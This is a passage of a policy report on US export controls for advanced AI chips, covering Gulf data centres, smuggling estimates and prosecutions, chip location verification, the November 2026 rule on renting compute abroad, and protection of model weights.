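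Its two main examples are the Shaheen III supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university, and G42's own compliance framework. KAUST built its controls from the conditions in its export licence and still met its research timetable. In June 2026, Shaheen III ranked 22nd among the world's supercomputers. G42 has used its framework to produce AI models, including the Arabic language model JAIS 2.

Alvarez & Marsal has a commercial interest in both examples, as it discloses in a footnote. It is the Commerce Department's approved security consultant for the KAUST machine, and its team helped design the G42 framework while at another firm. It could also gain business if the government required such consultants elsewhere.

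The examples show that a site can do good technical work under strict controls. They are much weaker evidence that the controls prevent misuse, because a supercomputer's ranking doesn't show who has used it. An audit that matched every chip to the delivery records and every large job to an approved customer would provide that evidence. The firm accepts that both projects had advantages that later sites probably won't have, including support from heads of state and individually negotiated licences.

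Someone also has to require the audits. At KAUST, the export licence requires them. G42 no longer needs a licence for new chips, so BIS has lost the most obvious way to require an audit there. BIS could regain that power in April 2027 by making an independent audit a condition of staying on the approved list. It would then have to decide who chooses the auditor, who pays and who is liable for a missed violation. Alvarez & Marsal leaves most of these questions open.

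G42 says it plans to build compliance and "cryptographic accountability" into the computing hardware. This could give auditors better records, but someone outside the company would still have to check that the records were complete.

### Releasing chips in stages

A government can also approve a large order in stages and release each batch of chips only after checking how the buyer used the previous one. The November 2025 approvals worked as a first stage, whether or not officials intended this. The buyer has a reason to comply as long as the remaining chips are worth more to it than anything it could gain by breaking the terms.

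That leverage is strongest early on, because a buyer with a full site needs new chips mainly to replace old ones, and the threat of withholding them takes longer to work. In July 2026, G42 had only a first batch and wanted many times more. The exemption gave up this leverage for nine months, though the April deadline could restore some of it. Letting the approval expire would end licence-free deliveries, but G42 would keep the chips it had already bought.

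Staging makes honest buyers wait. Soliman complains that the time between approval and delivery is undefined, and that chips lose value during the wait as newer models appear. Chavez worries that slow reviews will send customers to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. A fixed timetable would help with both problems. For example, BIS could promise to inspect each batch within 60 days of installation and release the next if it found no serious breach.

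BIS would need enough inspectors to keep that promise. It could concentrate them on a few large sites in the Gulf, where it knows the buyers and the addresses. It lacks this information for smuggled chips because smugglers buy through front companies.

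## How controlled chips are diverted and how diversion is detected

Manufacturers sell most diverted AI chips to companies that may legally own them, and someone further down the supply chain then passes the chips to a barred buyer, usually in China. Nvidia's public position on smuggling has changed. In spring 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" that its AI chips were being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* (2025). Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, and *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he now accepts that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

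### From a lawful sale to a barred buyer

Other companies usually build Nvidia's chips into servers and sell the servers to cloud firms and data centre operators. In a typical diversion, a company outside China buys servers as if for its own use, and brokers then move them to traders or users in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese authorities have little reason to stop the last step. The chances to notice a diversion come before the servers are sold there.

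The seller has the first and often the best chance to detect diversion. It knows how much each customer has bought, and it can ask whether the customer has the buildings and electricity to use it all. In the largest case so far, prosecutors allege that the buyer could not have stored or used the servers it was ordering. But a seller that asks such questions may lose the sale. After the indictment in that case, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren urged the Commerce Department to pause licences to export Nvidia's chips to China and Southeast Asia. They argued that officials could no longer rely on assurances from executives with money at stake, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026).

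Customs officers see the paperwork for one shipment, which may be accurate about the first destination even if the chips are later sent elsewhere. They can learn more by comparing two countries' records. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

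An inspector can visit the buyer and check that the chips are there. This provides the most direct evidence, but the inspector needs an address, the host government's cooperation and a buyer willing to open the racks.

Diversion can also begin at the factory. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren says Huawei used a shell company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC. An end-use check on Nvidia's customers would not have found these chips. The foundry rule of January 2025 was a response to this case.

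### How many chips have reached China?

Nobody has counted the diverted chips, so every total is an estimate. Epoch AI made two estimates in H100-equivalents, one from the sellers' side of the trade and one from the buyers' side.

The first estimate started with the diversions alleged in indictments and news investigations during 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted compute has been discovered. The median result was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

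For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. It assumed that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI then combined the two results, giving more weight to the first.

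| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

In Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips account for about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. CNAS estimated that they supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. That range is so wide that smuggling could be either a minor source of China's compute or one of its main sources.

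The three estimates do not independently confirm each other. The newsletter ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI took its dealer model largely from CNAS.

The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate, which is close to a guess. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (about a third). It allows for a range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a footnote gives the upper limit as 60. At 10 per cent, nine chips go undetected for each one found, compared with one for every four found at 80 per cent.

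Two cases also make up nearly 90 per cent of the computing power in the list of allegations. Supermicro, an American server maker whose employees are under indictment, accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the Singaporean company Megaspeed for about 111,000. Neither case has been tried. If the Megaspeed allegation turned out to be wrong, the total would fall by two-fifths.

The Malaysian trade gap is useful because it doesn't depend on the CNAS model. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $31,000 per chip. At that price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips, or about a fifth of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in those two years. But countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and not every server contains AI chips. Smuggled goods can also be missing from both countries' records.

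C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found further signs of diversion in six months of government records. It counted only chips that the documents named, and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. I put little trust in any single central estimate, but several hundred thousand H100-equivalents is a reasonable reading of the evidence as a whole.

### What the prosecutions show

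The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that prosecutors have charged seventeen defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the current administration. Three cases show how long a scheme can run before prosecutors bring charges.

In August 2025, prosecutors in California charged two people over exports by a company called ALX Solutions. Prosecutors say the shipments ran for almost three years, from October 2022, the month of the first chip controls, to July 2025. Epoch AI puts the quantity at about 1,600 H100s.

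The Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling chips in a scheme that began in October 2024. According to Epoch AI's reading of the plea deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China.

In a far larger case, the Supermicro indictment of March 2026 accuses employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. It alleges that $510 million of them reached China in April and May 2025. The indictment came about ten months after those shipments, and the alleged scheme had begun earlier. The charges have not been proven.

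The government acted sooner than the time to an indictment suggests. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on shipments to the front company long before prosecutors made the case public. But a hold doesn't recover chips that have already shipped. If operators replace their chips every four years, as the Carnegie model assumes, a chip shipped at the start of a three-year scheme is past most of its useful life before anyone is charged.

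Policy changes can also complicate a prosecution. In a Houston smuggling case, the judge told prosecutors to hand over White House communications about the decision to allow some chip sales to China. In June he dropped the demand and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

More prosecutions could mean more smuggling, better enforcement or both. Prosecutions also lag behind smuggling; the 2026 indictment, for example, concerns shipments from 2025 and earlier. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, because smugglers switched to more powerful chips. Tighter rules on Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 also gave Chinese buyers a new reason to use the grey market.

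The cases prove that large diversions can get past sellers and customs officers, but they can't show what share of exported chips is diverted. BIS would have to inspect a random sample of buyers and publish the results for anyone to estimate that share.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the most disputed case. The official account comes from the joint statement of 16 November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against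 Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November, at least 22 months after the investigation began.

According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inspected Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2025) had raised the case with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in October 2025, calling Megaspeed a spin-off of a company owned by the Chinese government.

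Nvidia denies knowingly selling to a smuggler. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told senators he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" and promised to cooperate with any inquiry. Asked why Nvidia had stopped selling to the company, he said inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some of the boxes. That explanation fits the official timeline, but it doesn't establish how much the request for records the month before influenced the decision.

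In November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported that former officials accused the department of failing to act on evidence of smuggling. In December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported claims that Lutnick and his deputies had hindered investigations, and that some investigators had turned to the FBI. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that House Democrats asked Lutnick whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry. They gave him until 1 December to produce records.

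The two departments describe the transfer to the Justice Department as an ordinary step after a successful enforcement action, and say some of the public reporting is inaccurate. In their statement, they do not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

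Investigators often pause a civil inquiry to avoid interfering with a criminal one, so the pause alone is weak evidence of obstruction. Commerce's earlier delay is harder to explain. It was already investigating in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for records until May 2025, and Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed until June. Officials may have wanted to watch the shipments or may have been short of staff. If the insiders are right about interference, more investigators would not have solved the problem.

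### How much can inspectors check?

BIS detects violations partly through end-use checks, which are visits to foreign buyers before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive. Export control officers posted abroad, including one in the UAE, do some of these checks. They cover every kind of controlled item, so they must divide their time between AI chips and other goods such as aircraft parts and machine tools.

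The best recent evidence on the quality of these checks concerns Russia. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined how BIS looked for breaches of the Russia and Belarus export controls in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. It found weaknesses in how BIS chose high-risk shipments to check, recorded and rated the results, and followed up on suspected violations. BIS agreed with four of the six recommendations.

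The audit did not cover AI chips, and it describes BIS under the previous administration. But BIS relies on the same kind of check for chips, and a chip shipment to a new front company may be harder to identify than a shipment of goods the Russian army is known to need.

The agency is getting more money for this work, including funding for hundreds of new enforcement posts in its 2026 budget. According to the joint statement, penalties have also increased eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export cases, and one very large fine could account for much of the increase.

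Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google. Many AI chips never leave the United States, so inspectors do not have to check them all, but no enforcement agency can expect its staff to grow 2.5-fold every year.

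Fortunately, inspectors don't need to count every chip. Suppose an inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random from the delivery records and asks to see those chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips has gone, the probability that all *n* are present is:

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, *f* would be 0.37, and a sample of ten would reveal at least one missing chip 99 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent were missing, the inspector would need a sample of about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. The sample size needed hardly changes with the size of the site, so checking a site with 100,000 chips takes little more work than checking one with 10,000.

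The work of oversight depends more on the number of buyers and sites, and on whether buyers cooperate, than on how much computing power is deployed. A few huge campuses are easier to sample than hundreds of small buyers, some of which exist only on paper. This weakens the critics' premise that the work grows with deployment.

### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification would let officials check where chips are without visiting them. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

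A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, which proves that this particular chip replied. The server measures the time *t* between sending the number and receiving the answer. Because the signal had to travel both ways, the chip can be no further away than:

*distance* = 300 km × *t* / 2, with *t* in milliseconds

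Suppose a server in Singapore checks the location of a chip that is meant to be just across the border in Malaysia. A reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least about 13 milliseconds. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

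A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, but it can't make a poor connection faster. A chip that doesn't reply at all might be in China, in a warehouse or broken. If 1 per cent of a million chips didn't reply, officials would have 10,000 leads to follow up and too few inspectors to do it.

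The method also depends on the secret key staying secret, and it can't show who is using a chip or for what. A chip in the right place could still be serving a Chinese company over the network.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 technical checks of this kind and found that the most ambitious are the least ready. Cloud companies' billing records can already show who used how many chips and for how long. Software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only in tests where operators were not trying to hide anything. Meters built into chips to count their calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to spread widely. By then, operators would have replaced most of the chips they are installing today.

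### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would have required chip makers to include location verification before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It gives the commerce secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, according to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that this mechanism could be a location signal, an inspection or a statement from the company. If the secretary chose company statements, the requirement would add little to what sellers already promise.

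Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, and a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming has time to prepare.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100s. It also says no new technology could meet the trade associations' demand for proof that it works worldwide before anyone deploys it.

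Both sides may be partly right, since a system that works in a trial can still produce too many false alarms across millions of chips. Nvidia has deployed its own system, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang says helps detect smuggling. He also told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

Another worry is that hackers or governments could exploit a tracking feature to disable chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the draft bill does not require a kill switch and bars features that would weaken cybersecurity. The bill leaves more intrusive measures, such as remotely slowing a chip, for later study.

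The bill is not yet law, but its chances have improved. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and related chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported on 8 December that the House had included it in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. If the bill becomes law this month with its one-year deadline intact, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. It would cover chips that companies export or transfer after that date, so a chip already in a foreign data centre would not be covered until someone moved it.

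## Renting controlled chips through foreign data centres

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them over a network from a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. The chips stay in the data centre, so the company doesn't have to smuggle them. Until November 2026, American export rules did not clearly prohibit this.

### Why renting fell outside the rules

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands. A company that rents computing power sends data and receives results, while the operator keeps the chips. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power this way was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS likewise held that letting a foreigner use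 a program on an American server was not an export, provided the user could not download the code.

The opinions mattered much more after October 2022, when BIS first restricted AI chips. A Chinese company could rent H100s abroad, even though no American exporter could sell it those chips without a licence. The 2023 rule on sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China did not prevent this, because the buyer of the chips was a Malaysian or Singaporean operator and the Chinese company was only its customer.

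Some rentals still carried legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that its controls on weapons and military intelligence could apply to chips used to train AI models for companies headquartered in China. But an operator with an ordinary commercial customer had little reason to think it needed a licence.

### Attempts to close the gap

Members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill against such rentals in July 2023, but it did not become law. That October, BIS asked the public how it should deal with foreign customers who rent compute to develop advanced AI models. BIS therefore knew about the problem at least 37 months before its rule took effect.

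In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models with dangerous potential. The rule would also have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, but not a Malaysian company renting out its own chips. The department had not finished the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

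Congress also considered giving Commerce explicit power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not. The House passed a new version in January 2026. In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the bill among the legislation "on the way".

The AI Diffusion Rule would have closed part of the gap if BIS had enforced it. According to JD Supra, the rule required some top-tier buyers to certify that they would not transfer chips outside that tier, and it counted renting out access as a transfer.

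For several months in 2026, the rules on remote users were stricter for some chip sales to China than for sales to Malaysia. Under the January policy on H200s, an exporter selling to a data centre in China has to describe how the buyer screens its customers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that the exporter must also list any intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. An exporter selling more powerful chips to a Malaysian company needed no licence, so it filed no application listing remote users.

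The administration was meanwhile working on a broader fix. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a scaled-down version of the AI Diffusion Rule that officials might share with industry as soon as September. In November, days before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested the rule could help the Commerce Department answer critics of its handling of Megaspeed.

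BIS could probably have written a rule for rented compute years earlier, so a lack of legal power does not explain the delay well. The November rule regulates the supply of chips to data centres that will rent them to certain companies, not renting itself. BIS had used the same technique in October 2022 to restrict chips bound for Chinese supercomputers.

### How much compute have Chinese companies rented?

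Nobody has published a reliable total for the computing rented this way. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not quantify it when announcing the rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, Representative John Moolenaar, said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years" but gave no figure.

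Nvidia's behaviour suggests the rental business was large. In early November, before the rule came out, the company reportedly told its cloud partners abroad to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue from customers outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the objection that this "will definitely hurt business". The limit could hurt business only if some partners were earning about half their revenue or more from Chinese customers.

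The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a 100-megawatt site takes in nearly $200 million a month, or about $2.4 billion a year. At that rate, $12.58 billion would rent about 520 megawatts for one year, or 130 megawatts for four. 130 megawatts is about 1 per cent of the power that the world's AI chips needed in January 2026.

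That figure roughly indicates the scale of the affected deals, but it is a poor measure of all Chinese renting because it leaves out rentals that continued and any that SemiAnalysis did not find. Some of the delayed deals may also have had non-Chinese customers. Nanos and colleagues' separate figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts covers restricted Nvidia chips that physically ended up in China, not rentals.

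### What the November rule requires

The rule has two main licence requirements for data centres, one based on the customer and one on the country. It also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

Under the customer requirement, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The data centre can be anywhere, so a Chinese company's rental in Japan counts the same as one in Malaysia.

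An operator can also need a licence long after it receives the chips. Export rules treat a change in an item's use or user as a "transfer", even if the item stays in the same country. So an operator that buys chips for local customers needs a licence if it later starts renting a significant amount of compute to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster add that companies can't rely on the usual allowance for foreign-made products with a small share of American content.

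The country requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. It excludes sales to companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, provided the supplier reports them. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are monthly. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

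The table applies both requirements to a new delivery of chips.

| Data centre | Licence because of the customer? | Licence because of the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia, with only local customers | No | Yes |
| American-owned, in Malaysia, with only local customers | No | No, if the supplier reports the sale |
| American-owned, in Malaysia, renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes | No, if the supplier reports the sale |
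| Japanese-owned, in Japan, renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes | No |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan, renting 500 H100s to a Chinese company | No | No |

BIS will review applications under the customer requirement case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can finish by 21 December under certain conditions. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

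At least one route appears to remain open, because the rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, not to chips that stay in the United States. A Chinese company could therefore still rent chips in an American data centre, unless another restriction applies. The customer-identity rule proposed in 2024 would at least have made the operator check who the customer was.

### How many chips are "significant"?

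The threshold is more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. The unit combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and BIS uses whichever number length gives the highest result. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. A GB300 can perform about 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 60,000.

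| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| GB300 | About 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72. A Chinese company could rent two full racks from a data centre without triggering the customer requirement, but a third would take the total to nearly 13 million. Soliman's estimate implies about two kilowatts a chip, so 200 GB300s would draw about 0.4 megawatts, or 0.4% of the power of a 100-megawatt site.

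A cluster of 760 H100s is still enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. An H800 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so 760 of either would have needed about five months. DeepSeek's figure excludes its earlier experiments, and training a leading model in 2026 may take far more compute. The threshold therefore seems low enough to cover most serious training, though it would also cover many smaller customers.

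The rule's limit is far stricter than Nvidia's quota. If revenue is proportional to chips, an operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and still meet the quota. Under the rule, it would need a licence to rent those companies more than about 760.

Because the threshold is fixed in TPP, the number of chips it allows will fall as chips improve. Unless officials raise the limit, the rule will cover more rentals and BIS will receive more applications.

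Operators can't avoid the threshold simply by dividing a customer's work between buildings. Morrison Foerster explain that compute adds up across "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Two linked sites that each rent out 400 H100s would together exceed the threshold, although neither would alone.

How to count several customers at one site is less clear. Morrison Foerster describe the limit as applying to compute for Chinese and other covered "companies", whereas Wiley refer to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s, their combined use exceeds the threshold, but each is far below it. The word "aggregate" in the rule favours adding them together. Morrison Foerster recommend that the industry address both the threshold and the counting method in its comments.

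A Chinese company could also spread its rentals, for example by taking 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. That would give it 7,000 chips without putting any operator over the limit. Training one large model across ten distant sites would be slow, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model is much easier to split, since each site can answer different users. The rule will therefore probably restrict training models more than running them. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis similarly expects that Chinese labs may train at home and run their models overseas.

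### Can operators know who is renting?

The customer requirement depends on what a supplier knows when it ships or transfers the chips. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

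Tracing ownership can be hard. The law firm Parker Poe (2026), writing about the suspended affiliates rule, warns that standard export clauses in commercial contracts do not cover it. European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions can also conflict with American demands for information. The headquarters test raises the same problems, although it is simpler than the affiliates rule, which may require companies to add up several owners' shares.

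The check is affordable for a customer large enough to matter. At $10 per chip-hour, the starting rent in the Carnegie model, 200 chips running all year cost about $17.5 million. An operator can reasonably ask a customer spending that much to document its parent company. Resellers are harder to check because they rent a large block of compute and divide it among customers the operator never meets. The rule covers indirect access, so the operator would need the reseller to identify those customers. A Chinese founder could also set up a genuine headquarters in Singapore, and officials would then have to decide whether the company was still Chinese.

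An exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that people see online, makes the job harder. BIS does not require a licence for these systems because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. But a customer can use the same chips to run a recommender and train a language model on the same day. Ansari's review found that software can often recognise AI training when nobody is hiding it, but a customer trying to abuse the exemption would have a reason to hide it.

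BIS can see much less than the operator. It has no general right to enter a foreign company's data centre, so it relies on licence conditions, the host government's cooperation and what companies choose to disclose. BIS could make access to billing records a condition of every licence under the new rule and check a sample of the records against the operator's network logs. Without such access, it may depend on whistleblowers and suppliers' own reports.

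The monthly reports will give BIS information about American-owned sites in the five countries, whose operators are the buyers it already trusts most. For other sites, its strongest tool is the threat of cutting off new chips. It has also threatened to impose import restrictions and a lower export status on countries that tolerate evasion, which gives governments a reason to watch their own operators.

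### Is it fair to earlier deployments?

Some operators built their businesses on BIS's published view that renting was not an export. When BIS clarified its rules on sales to Chinese subsidiaries in May 2026, it also said that "until further notice" genuine data centre operators following the regulations did not have to stop using their chips because of that guidance, according to Crowell & Moring.

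The November rule gave that notice. Requiring a licence for future service is a normal use of regulatory power, and investors in this industry had been reading about the gap for years. The 90-day deadline is harsher, because a rental contract may run much longer and the operator can't control how quickly BIS answers. An operator that misses the deadline risks its next purchase, not a fine for past rentals. BIS may have chosen that penalty because an operator that continues an old service has not changed how it uses the chips, so there may be no new transfer to license.

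BIS also comments on whether earlier deployments were legal. Morrison Foerster call these assertions "significant but contestable", and operators can point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014. Punishing an ordinary commercial rental from 2024 would be hard to justify after BIS had said for fifteen years that its rules did not apply. Punishment would be easier to justify if the operator had known that its customer was training models for weapons or military intelligence, since older controls already covered those uses.

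The short notice also made the change harder for companies, which had three days to read a 132-page text. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies. BIS did have a reason to avoid a long public debate, which would have given buyers time to stock up, as they did with high-bandwidth memory. But BIS had already taken three years, and press reports had revealed the plan, so surprise was less useful than it would have been in 2023.

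### Will renters turn to smugglers?

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company already needed a licence to own these chips in Malaysia, and renting them gives it nearly the same computing power. BIS worries that models trained on the chips could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Its reasoning is consistent, because if the restriction on buying is justified, leaving large rentals open defeats much of its purpose.

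Renting does have an advantage over smuggling for the United States. An operator can cut off a customer in minutes and has records of what the customer used, whereas the United States has no way to switch off a smuggled server in China. If the rule pushes some renters towards the black market, officials will lose the chance to monitor their computing.

Chinese buyers were already paying high prices for smuggled hardware before the rule. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million, as both renting abroad and buying permitted chips became harder. The higher price raises buyers' costs, but it also means smugglers can earn more. How much compute the rule denies to Chinese companies will therefore depend partly on whether BIS can also stop physical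 diversion.

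## Protecting model weights and other intellectual property abroad

The most valuable thing in a foreign data centre may be the file containing an AI model's weights. An American AI laboratory has to copy its model's weights to Emirati hardware to run the model there, and a thief who copies them from that hardware can run the model anywhere. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an export control on such weights. It never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026.

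### What a thief could take

| What is at risk | Who owns it | What protects it in law | Can anyone undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The laboratory that trained the model | Trade secret law and contracts; courts have not settled whether copyright applies | No, though stolen weights lose value as better models appear |
| Training methods | The laboratory, but its staff carry them in their heads | Trade secret law, confidentiality agreements and sometimes patents | No, because a rival can't unlearn a method |
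| Chip and server designs | The designer, such as Nvidia; the data centre owns only the hardware | Patents, trade secret law, copyright in the software and export controls | In part, since a court can block sales of copies in its own country |
| Customers' data | The customer, or the people the data describe | Privacy law and contracts, which differ by country | No, though customers can change passwords and claim damages |
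| Joint inventions | Whoever the contract names, or else usually all the inventors' employers | Patent law and contracts | Often, since a court can correct a patent's ownership |

Anyone with enough chips to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen training method takes more work to exploit, but it can improve every later model the thief builds. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, reports that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

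Methods are also harder to guard than weights, because a laboratory can keep weights on a few servers, while a method may be in code, documents, slides and conversations. The RAND team consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways methods could leak. The experts worried most about people, including employees who give something away at a conference or a party. Know-how can also leak through a model's outputs, wherever the hardware is. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move one model's reasoning into another.

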